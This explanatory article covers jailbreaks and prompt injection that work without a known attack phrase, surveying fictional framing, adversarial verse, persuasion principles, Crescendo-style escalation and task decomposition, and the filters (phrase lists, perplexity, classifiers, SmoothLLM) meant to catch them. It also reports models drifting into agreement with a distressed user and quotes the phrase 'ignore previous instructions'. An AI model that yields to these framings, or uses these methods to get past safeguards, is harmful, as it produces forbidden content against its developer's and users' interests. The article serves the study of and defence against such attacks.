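# Jailbreaks that steer a model without a known attack phrase, and why they are hard to filter

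## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and filters

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted to integers, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do agents that browse the web or write code for a user. Because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance, the model can refuse a prompt one time and answer the same prompt the next.

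Developers first train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token. After this pre-training, the model continues whatever kind of document its input resembles. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if the first came from an exam paper. To turn the model into an assistant, developers then show it example conversations and reward the replies that raters prefer, until a helpful reply is the most probable continuation of a question. They also train it to refuse some requests, such as a request for working malware, which is usually called safety training. This training makes refusals more probable but does not install a rule, so the model is likely to refuse requests that resemble those in training and less certain to refuse others. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer on the subject, attributes this weakness to developers wanting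 a model that follows instructions but also refuses some of them.

### One stream of tokens

In a finished product, the user's message is only part of what the model receives. The input usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that built the application. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow, often with outside material such as a web page or an email that the application has fetched. Software joins all of it into one sequence. In *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of his posts on the subject, the software developer Simon Willison stresses that any difference between an instruction and a piece of data is then only a difference between integers in a list.

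Role tags give current models some help in telling the parts of the stream apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these tags mark each stretch as system text, user text, tool output, the model's own reasoning or its reply to the user. The tags are also supposed to rank the text, so that system text outranks user text, and the model can use tool output, such as a web page, to inform its answer but never follows instructions in it. But the tags are themselves tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give them.

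It seems to learn this imperfectly. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal numbers. Because the wording was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. It scored 83% with no tags and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, so the probe was responding to how the text sounded. One conversation is thin evidence, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models, where text in a user's style still registered mostly as user text after they had labelled it as tool output.

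### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it not to do. The user is the attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", which covers the filters around a model as well as its training.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text in a web page, an email or another document to make the model act against the wishes of its user or of the operator who runs the application. For example, a user might ask an assistant to go through her inbox, where one email contains an order to forward her password-reset messages to a stranger. If the assistant complies, she is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes the same distinction and compares prompt injection to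 phishing.

In practice, people use these terms inconsistently. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His own definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application to join a trusted prompt to untrusted text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology classifies jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. The categories also overlap. A user who writes a message that imitates a system prompt is attempting a jailbreak, and Ye and colleagues also count this as an injection because low-ranked text is imitating high-ranked text.

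A filter against prompt injection can treat any instruction in a web page as suspect, because instructions to an assistant don't belong there. Users are entitled to give instructions, so an instruction in a user's message is not evidence of a jailbreak, and a jailbreak filter has to assess what the instruction is for.

### How "ignore previous instructions" became the standard example

The phrase became famous over a few days in September 2022, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted a series of experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known model. (The post dates from the 12th according to The Decoder and from the 11th according to Willison, who wrote about it the next day; time zones probably explain the difference.) Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 did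 so. He then added a long warning to his own directions that the text might contain tricks and that GPT-3 must translate it anyway, but GPT-3 still output the mocking phrase.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a careless program runs them. A Twitter user had already written of a "prompt-injection attack" in May, and the security company Preamble had privately reported the flaw on 3 May (*Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, 2022). The phrase probably reached a wider audience because of remoteli.io, a bot released by a recruitment start-up on 15 September that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat its own instructions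 and, in one case, to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

The attack worked because of how applications used GPT-3. A developer wrote an instruction, the program added outside text after it, and the model received both as one prompt. The prompt had no role tags, and the model had not been trained to prioritize some speakers' instructions over others'. If the outside text included an instruction cancelling the developer's, following the later instruction was a natural way to continue the text.

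Early fixes for prompt injection did not work. Goodside tried putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks inside a fixed format, but another user got around this. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instruction and input, but an injection in the input field still worked. Most providers have since added a separate system prompt. Willison noted in an August 2024 update to *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) that this helps but is not fully reliable.

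Crude prompt injections have become much less effective. Ye and colleagues hid a fake user command, repeated 100 times, in a web page and had agents summarise the page. Most of the models they tested followed the command in 0 to 2% of attempts, but gpt-oss-20b followed it in 26%. The low rates don't show whether the models recognised that a command in a web page carries no authority or only matched it to attacks they met in training. The second kind of resistance gives no protection against an attack that looks different.

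### Where a filter can stand

A filter is a separate check that passes or blocks a model's input or output without changing the model. When it blocks something, the user typically gets a stock refusal. However, a blocked request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, goes to a less capable model instead.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, sorts them partly by position. An input filter reads the prompt before the model runs, so a blocked attack uses almost no computing. An output filter reads the reply, which is a large advantage because a jailbreak has to end in forbidden content, and that content may be obvious even if the prompt was innocuous. However, an output filter adds delay because it must wait for text to check. Monitors work between these two stages, reading the model's internal numbers while it generates the reply. This requires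 access to those numbers, which a developer has but a customer renting the model over the internet normally does not.

Filters also differ in how much text they check at once. Some check single tokens, others a whole prompt or reply, and some the entire conversation. Checking the entire conversation matters because a user can split a request across several messages, each acceptable on its own.

The simplest filter is a list of phrases or text patterns to block. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but it catches only what someone thought to list. It can also block harmless text. Willison pointed out in 2022 that a translation service with a filter against prompt injection could not translate his blog post about prompt injection.

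A second method computes a statistical score. The usual one is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

so ordinary prose scores low and a string of random characters scores high. Developers took it up because some automated attacks append a jumble of characters that no person would write. The filter blocks any text above a chosen score, whatever the text means.

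Developers build classifiers by collecting and labelling examples of attacks and harmless prompts, then training a smaller model to estimate how likely a new text is to be an attack. Prompt Guard and OpenAI's moderation model are examples. Wang and colleagues expect classifiers to generalise better than lists to unseen attacks, though classifiers need a lot of training data.

The method that takes the most compute uses a second language model to judge the text. Llama Guard assigns unsafe text to a category of harm. SelfDefend has a model summarise the prompt's purpose, then decide whether that purpose makes it a jailbreak. A model used this way can consider context and give reasons, but the attacker can also write instructions to it in the text it is judging. Willison raised this objection as early as September 2022. An example circulating at the time included a line asking the detector to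 report that nothing was wrong.

### Two kinds of error

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. If a filter screens the model's inputs, an attempt has to get past both the filter and the model. For example, if the filter lets through 20% of attempts and the model refuses 75% of those, the attack success rate is 5%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks or flags.

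Neither number means much without knowing how replies were judged and how many tries the attacker had. Another classifier often decides which replies count as forbidden, so two teams can report different rates for the same attack. The number of tries matters even more. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty tries succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This is roughly why Willison thinks a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security.

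Most filters other than phrase lists produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which they block. Take an invented filter that scores messages from 0 to 1, and a day's traffic of 1,000 harmless messages and 20 attacks:

| Block at or above | Attacks that pass | Harmless messages blocked | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 of 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 20 | 30 | 3% |
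| 0.2 | 1 of 20 | 150 | 15% |

Every row uses the same filter with a different threshold. Each lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Because attacks are rare, harmless messages soon make up most of what the filter blocks. At a threshold of 0.2, they account for 150 of the 169 blocked messages. To stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless messages, a developer needs a score that better separates the two.

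According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" larger than at any earlier launch. Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards within days. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging work. Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

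All of this assumes that attacks and ordinary messages differ in something a filter can score. By May 2023, Willison had an example that challenged this assumption. He diverted a model from a summarising task with a text that did not tell it to ignore anything. The text made the summary look finished and then set a new task. A list of phrases has nothing to match there, and perplexity is little help because the sentences are plain English. A filter might still detect that a document contains instructions. That clue is missing in a semantic jailbreak, where a user writes fluent prose and the attack depends on the meaning of the whole prompt or conversation, because users normally give instructions.

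## What it means to steer a model without an attack phrase

A tester can check, at least roughly, whether a jailbreak depends on an attack phrase by running three tests. In the removal test, she deletes short spans of the prompt one at a time and resubmits the rest. If one deletion ends the attack, the attack probably depended on that span. In the paraphrase test, she rewords the prompt but keeps its meaning and framing, to see whether it still works. In the fluency test, she judges whether the text reads like something a person would ordinarily write. A semantic jailbreak still works after any single deletion and after rewording, and it reads like ordinary writing.

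Goodside's 2022 attack on GPT-3 passes only two of the tests. It was in plain English, and other wordings of the same command would probably have worked. But it fails the removal test, because without the clause telling GPT-3 to ignore the directions, the model would have had only a phrase to translate.

A model's answers depend partly on chance, so a single refusal after a deletion is weak evidence. The tester has to submit each version of the prompt many times and compare success rates, so the outcome is usually a matter of degree.

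### Suffixes, codes and honest role-play

Automated attacks search for machine-optimised suffixes, which are strings appended to a forbidden request. These suffixes usually fail the removal test, because the model refuses the request once the suffix is deleted. Many are also gibberish and fail the fluency test, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOUBTPROBE* that some optimised prompts stay fairly fluent. The tests apply to the text, not to how the attacker found it, so a fluent prompt that works through its meaning counts as semantic even if a program wrote it.

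The removal test isn't enough by itself because an attacker can encode the request by writing it in a cipher, spreading it over a code-like list or misspelling the words that would give it away. If the encoding runs through the entire text, no short span carries it. But the result doesn't read like ordinary text, and rewording it in plain language exposes the request.

Honest role-play trivially passes all three tests. If a user asks the model to play a medieval innkeeper, there is no attack to remove, and any wording will work. This isn't a jailbreak because the model does nothing its developer trained it not to do. The tests only sort attacks by form, so one has to look at what the model did to know whether there was an attack.

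### A fictional role or a false situation

The oldest way to steer a model is probably to give it a fictional role. The user asks the model to speak as a character, or sets a task inside a story, so that the forbidden content becomes what the character would say next. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, describe the effect as ambiguity about whether the model's refusal policies still apply inside the fiction. The best-known examples are the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") prompts, which users copied from one another. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, note that input filters can effectively block fixed prompts like these once someone has discovered them. A new character in a new story may have the same effect without repeating a sentence from the old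 prompt.

A user can also leave the model in its own role and misdescribe the situation. The Indian Express reported two cases. When researchers at the security firm LayerX told Claude that they were testing a network's defences with a simulated attack, it would attack the network. A team at the University of Technology Sydney called the exercise a simulation and got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with visuals and posts for specific platforms. These cases show that the method can work, but the newspaper gives no success rates for either.

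A real security tester might type exactly what LayerX typed, and the text doesn't show whether the statement is true. The loophole was still open when the article appeared, weeks after LayerX had reported it. Closing it might also have prevented companies from using Claude to defend their networks.

### A change of style

In late 2025, Bisconti and colleagues tested whether verse alone could get a model to answer a request it would refuse in prose. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short metaphorical scene ending in one explicit instruction. The requests behind the poems concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They sent each poem once, as a single message, to 25 models from nine providers, using the default safety settings.

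They also ran a larger and better controlled experiment. They took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each into verse without adding harmful detail. Every model then received both versions. Three models judged the replies by majority vote, and human annotators checked a sample of 600. The table shows attack success rates for some of the 25 models:

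| Model | 1,200 prompts in prose | Same prompts in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 7.5% | 71.9% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

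The 62% rate for the hand-written poems attracted the most attention, but there are no prose rates for the same requests to compare it with. The rise from 8.1% to 43.1% is better evidence that the style matters. "Universal" in the title is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose, and GPT-5 nano refused all 20 hand-written poems. But a low rate on the converted prompts doesn't show that a model is safe against carefully written poems. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 7 of the 20 hand-written poems, although 20 is a small number and these poems covered different topics from the larger set.

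The judging also leaves some doubt about the absolute rates. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, was one of the three judges and was among the models tested. The judges could mark a reply unsafe for going along with a harmful request, even if the reply contained nothing usable. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they also cite evidence that model judges exaggerate how often replies are unsafe. The comparison between prose and verse is less affected because the same judges scored both. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) notes that the study was still a preprint without peer review in December 2025.

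If verse has this effect, perhaps one feature of it, such as rhyme, acts as an attack phrase. Some of the same researchers tested this with what amounts to a removal test in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). They used one model, Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems. They removed poetic devices from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added the same devices to prose that the model had refused, using 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts for each device or combination.

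No single device was necessary or sufficient. On average, changing a device flipped the result in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, while adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. Those seven flipped because a blunt word had been replaced with a milder synonym to make the rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself. Sorokoletova and colleagues then varied the vocabulary directly. The outcome changed when they put the explicit harmful words back into the poems and when they took them out of the prose, but not when they substituted moderately neutral terms.

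These results come from one fairly small model and 30 pairs per change, so they are suggestive at best. The poems contained no phrase whose deletion reliably ended the attack, but adding a plain word could end it, which matters for filter design. The paraphrase test also needs a qualification, because a poem may still work when reworded as another poem but fail when reworded as a blunt request. The tester therefore has to keep the style when rewording.

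Researchers have run related tests on newer models, though with different prompts. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) again started from AILuminate prompts and rewrote them in five styles, including bureaucratic jargon, theological dispute and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, the original prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 15.6% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2%.

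The rewritten prompts change more than the style, since they also give the model an analytical task such as interpreting a text or resolving a debate, so these figures aren't a retest of the poems. The judges also had instructions to mark doubtful replies as unsafe, which probably raises the rates. The benchmark does show that the weakness extends beyond verse and that models of early 2026 still had it, to very different degrees.

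### Persuasion

A persuasive jailbreak gives the model a social reason to comply, such as the authority of the person asking. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) describes an early version that used a second language model to rewrite requests according to a catalogue of persuasion techniques. A group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School later ran more controlled experiments. Its members include Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose book *Influence* describes seven principles of persuasion.

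*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the group's preliminary study, found that persuasion raised compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72% across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. For each principle of persuasion, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, for a total of 126,000.

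Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 pairings of model and principle, significantly so in 19. The results by principle, pooled over models and substances, were:

| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
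| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The researchers used a pilot to pick substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to make a change visible, but it puts the starting rates somewhere in the middle, so these rates don't estimate how often the models help with drug synthesis in general.

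The control rates range from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances, a wider spread than the effect of any principle. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the bare question, which had a rate of 47%. Four of the seven persuasive prompts had lower rates than that. An authority figure raised the rate compared with a stranger in the same prompt, but an attacker might have done better by leaving both out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that social cues affect these models, but much weaker evidence that each cue is a useful attack. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, since much depends on how a prompt words each one.

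It is also hard to tell whether models have become more resistant. The increase was roughly 40 points in the first study and 16 in the second, but the second used larger reasoning models and a harder request. These models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them. This may have helped in some conversations, but the average still went up under every principle, including liking.

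### Gradual escalation

Commitment had by far the largest effect. The average rise across the other six principles was only about 12 points. Commitment also differs from the others in taking two turns. The user first asked an easier, related question, and after the model answered it, asked for the real target. This is a short form of an attack that researchers at Microsoft had described two years earlier.

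Crescendo, the attack by Russinovich and colleagues, starts with a general question on the topic. Each later message refers to something in the model's last reply and asks for a little more of it, so the forbidden material builds up in the model's replies while the user's messages stay innocuous. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one. They also think it exploits models' tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* adds that a model that retains little of the conversation should resist the attack better.

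An automated version of the attack used GPT-4 to write the questions and judge the answers. Across 50 harmful tasks, attempts succeeded 56% of the time on average against GPT-4 and 83% against Gemini Pro. With ten attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks for GPT-4 and on all 50 for Gemini Pro. This way of counting attempts favors the attacker, because within a single attempt the program could erase a refused question from the conversation and rephrase it, up to ten times.

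Those models are long out of date, but researchers still test models with Crescendo. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tried it on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that had limited unseen single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attempts succeeded 54.2% of the time, though the automatic scorer's results did not always match the researchers' own definition of success. *PsychoPass* (2026) uses a shortened version with at most eight turns and two erased questions.

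Russinovich and colleagues also ran something close to a removal test on one short Crescendo conversation. They tried to get Llama 2 70B to produce a forbidden output, a paragraph containing a swear word. The conversation had three turns: a question about background, a question about the word's history, and a request to use the word, made without naming it. They estimated success from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual opening of a refusal.

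The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with all three turns, but only 17.3% without the first. When the last message used the word's euphemism instead of the original "it", success fell below 1%. Deleting the most influential sentence from the model's reply before the final request did not stop the probability of compliance from climbing to 100%.

The 17.3% figure is a problem for the definition, because the first turn was a single short sentence and deleting it nearly ended the attack. Read strictly, this Crescendo attack fails the removal test. But the deleted sentence was an ordinary question about the history of language. A filter that listed it would also block harmless questions, and the sentence would be useless in an attack with a different goal. An attack phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" can be added to almost any request. The removal test should therefore look for a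 span that the attack depends on and that is also recognisable outside that attack. Crescendo passes this version of the test.

The result below 1% resembles the one for poems in that stating the target plainly brought refusals back. This pattern may not generalize, because each experiment used only one model and Llama 2 was unusually quick to refuse prompts containing certain words.

### Splitting a task into parts

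In a decomposition attack, the user divides a forbidden task into smaller ones, has the model do each, and combines the results. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 forbidden tasks for agents with access to databases, code repositories and messaging systems. The tasks include data theft, falsified audit records and financial crime. A language model split each task into six parts on average.

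The task has to be divided so that no single instruction contains both the operation and the detail that reveals the harm. Adding a row to a database is harmless, for example, but adding a backdated row to an audit log is not. Kothamasu and colleagues showed each part on its own to three guard models, which rated about 97% of the parts harmless. That result was nearly guaranteed, because the splitting model was meant to make the parts look harmless. It is more informative that leading agents mostly refused the whole tasks but refused the parts far less often and could complete them.

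It is debatable whether this is a jailbreak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) observes that the attacker doesn't need to trick the model, because every question is harmless on its own. The developer trained the model to refuse the whole task, but no single reply goes against that training. If all the parts are in one conversation, it seems fair to say that the conversation led the model to do something forbidden, and the three tests can be applied to it. If the attacker spreads the parts over separate conversations, accounts or models, there is no whole prompt to test. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a case from November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyber-espionage campaign into subtasks for Claude Code and spread them over multiple interactions.

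### A novelist and a distressed user

Suppose a novelist asks for a speech in which her villain justifies a massacre. The request is fluent, uses a fictional role and contains no attack phrase, so it has the same form as a semantic jailbreak. If the developer permits dark fiction and the speech is only menacing, this is honest role-play. But if the villain explains how to make a working nerve agent, the novelist has jailbroken the model even if she only wanted realism, because the passage would be just as useful to a poisoner.

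Whether a conversation counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on the developer's rules, which differ between companies and change over time. Russinovich and colleagues counted it as a jailbreak when a model wrote a story in which one man cuts another with a knife during a fight. Many novelists would want such a scene, and a developer could reasonably allow it, in which case the same conversation would not be a jailbreak.

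In the second case, a person in distress talks to a chatbot for hours without making a forbidden request. Her messages get darker, the model's replies start to match their tone, and eventually it agrees with things it would have questioned at the start. The conversation would pass all three tests: no single sentence caused the change, other wordings would have had the same effect, and everything reads naturally. The mechanism may be much the same as in Crescendo, with each reply building on the last.

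But she did not set out to get the behaviour that the developer had trained the assistant to avoid, so it would be wrong to call her an attacker. A better term is persona drift, a movement away from the trained character that can happen without an attacker. She differs from the novelist because the novelist asked for the content she got, not because either had better motives. The distinction will still blur in practice, for instance if a user notices that a long conversation has made the model more agreeable and keeps it going for that reason.

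Blocking the novelist's villain would be a false alarm. The developer would want to protect the distressed user, but a filter that looks for attacks may miss her because she isn't attempting one.

### Whether the list can be complete

Under the three tests, neither a gibberish suffix nor a cipher is a semantic jailbreak. The tests are less decisive about requests in a language with little training data, which can also get past a model's refusals. Such a request passes all three because it is fluent to anyone who speaks the language, survives rewording within it and has no removable span. Yet it seems to succeed because of the language, since it means the same as the English version that the model refuses. The same could be said of a request written as a poem. If style counts as part of the way a text conveys meaning, both belong in the category. If it doesn't, both the poetry study and the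 rare languages fall outside the definition. The broader reading is more useful here, because a phrase list is equally ineffective against both.

The six directions also overlap, and a single attack can combine more than one. Several prompts in the persuasion study place the request in a fictional scene, the commitment technique is a two-step escalation, and the theological disputes used by Galisai and colleagues combine a style with a task.

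Yin and colleagues describe the space of jailbreaks as open-ended and hard to enumerate in advance, and the work on style supports this. It has moved from poems to folktales, and then to bureaucratic and theological prose. Piercosma Bisconti, who worked on the poetry study, told The Indian Express that poetry is "just one example" and that nearly any stylistic change could serve. A list of headings as broad as "change of style" might be complete even though a list of examples can't be, but such a heading also covers most of what honest users write. A filter therefore needs narrower entries, and the narrower they are, the more of them someone has to think of first.

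Any such list also includes only attacks that people have published. According to The Indian Express, some people who discover a new jailbreak keep it secret so that they can use it before companies block it.

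## Filters that look for known phrases or unusual strings

A list of blocked phrases misses any attack that doesn't contain one of them, which includes nearly all semantic jailbreaks. It also blocks harmless text that contains a listed phrase, such as a teacher's lesson on prompt injection. Broadening the list causes more false alarms. For example, an attacker can replace the "ignore" in "ignore previous instructions" with a synonym, so a developer might block every message in which a word like "ignore" or "disregard" appears near "instructions". But that would also block a shopper's question about whether she can ignore the washing instructions on a coat.

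### Trigger words

A classifier can end up reacting to single words, as a list does, although it learns from whole examples and should do better. Li and Liu (2024) tested for this in *InjecGuard* with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing words common in prompt injections. To find the words, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three, and the researchers checked by hand that they were harmless.

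Four open prompt-injection detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard, each wrongly flagged more than 40% of these harmless sentences. One of them, from ProtectAI, flagged a user's question about whether she could ignore a warning in her code. Its attention weights, which show roughly how much the model draws on each word, fell mostly on "ignore". Attention weights don't reliably explain a model's decisions, but Li and Liu also fed single tokens to their own detector, and it classed some of them as attacks. A single word can't be an attack, so this is more direct evidence that detectors learn to associate particular words with attacks.

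They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those words and retrained their detector on them. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and NotInject. Its NotInject score is probably inflated, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the new training sentences in much the same way as the test sentences. Two other guards, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, already did well on NotInject in 2024 but missed more of the real attacks.

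In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reported NotInject results for eight guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table shows false alarm rates by the number of trigger words in a sentence:

| Guard | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
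| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 113 sentences, so 0.9% is one sentence. Most differences amount to three or four sentences, and only Granite Guardian's rise from 2 false alarms to 12 is a clear trend.

The four detectors that did badly in 2024 were built to detect prompt injections, whereas these eight detect harmful content and should be less likely to react to "ignore", so the comparison doesn't show that detectors have mostly solved the problem since then. A guard can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. On six other benchmarks, two of ShieldGemma's three sizes averaged about 35 out of 100 on F1, a score that penalises both missed harm and false alarms, while LLaDA-Guard averaged 85.

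Guards of this kind also react to particular words, though for a harm guard the word is more likely to be "kill" than "ignore". Lek and colleagues also tested them on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard flagged about 12% of these prompts, WildGuard 23% and the smallest Granite Guardian 72%.

### Perplexity

Perplexity filters became attractive in 2023 with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that builds a suffix by replacing tokens over many rounds and keeping the replacements that make the model more likely to comply. The suffix is usually gibberish. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who proposed a filter against GCG, found that nearly 90% of its strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (cited in *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026).

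A perplexity filter blocks a prompt when the logarithm of its perplexity exceeds a threshold. That logarithm is an average over the prompt's tokens, so a long ordinary request can hide a short odd suffix. For example, if 200 tokens of plain English average 3 and a 20-token suffix averages 9, the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100, but the whole prompt averages about 3.5, a perplexity of about 35. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also describes a windowed filter, which averages over short stretches of the prompt and blocks the prompt if any of these averages is too high.

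The windowed version is also harder to evade. An attacker can set the search to favour fluent tokens as well as successful ones, but too much weight on fluency stops the suffix from working. At the highest fluency weight that still produced a working attack, nearly all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. This is good evidence that the windowed filter hinders automated searches for a suffix. Someone who writes a fluent story doesn't have to trade fluency against success, because the story can work without any odd tokens.

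*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Google's Gemini 1.5 models. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against automated attacks that produce unreadable strings, but poorly against those that produce readable text. The filter takes little extra compute because a model calculates the necessary probabilities anyway, but code, web addresses and mathematics can also score high and cause false alarms. Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce such errors by training a second classifier on perplexity and prompt length.

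The score also depends on the model that computes it. The 2024 survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* notes that attackers usually measure perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders tend to use a stronger one. A prompt that passes the attacker's check may therefore fail the defender's, but the choice of model is unlikely to matter for ordinary prose.

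Perplexity filtering works only if attacks have higher perplexity than the harmless text a service receives. If the two score about the same, lowering the threshold blocks harmless requests about as often as attacks.

### SmoothLLM

Other defences rely on machine-optimised suffixes being fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that such a suffix usually stops working if a small share of its characters change. A model can still read an ordinary question with the same number of typing errors.

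SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly changes a percentage *q* of the characters in each. It sends every copy to the model, and a judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, including in a tie, it returns one of the safe replies.

Let *α* be the probability that the changes to one copy break the attack. With independent copies, the probability that the defence succeeds is

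P(success) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *α*ᵗ · (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where *t* is the number of copies in which the attack breaks and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose them. For ten copies, the sum runs from 5 to 10:

| Chance that one copy breaks the attack (*α*) | Chance that the defence succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.006% |

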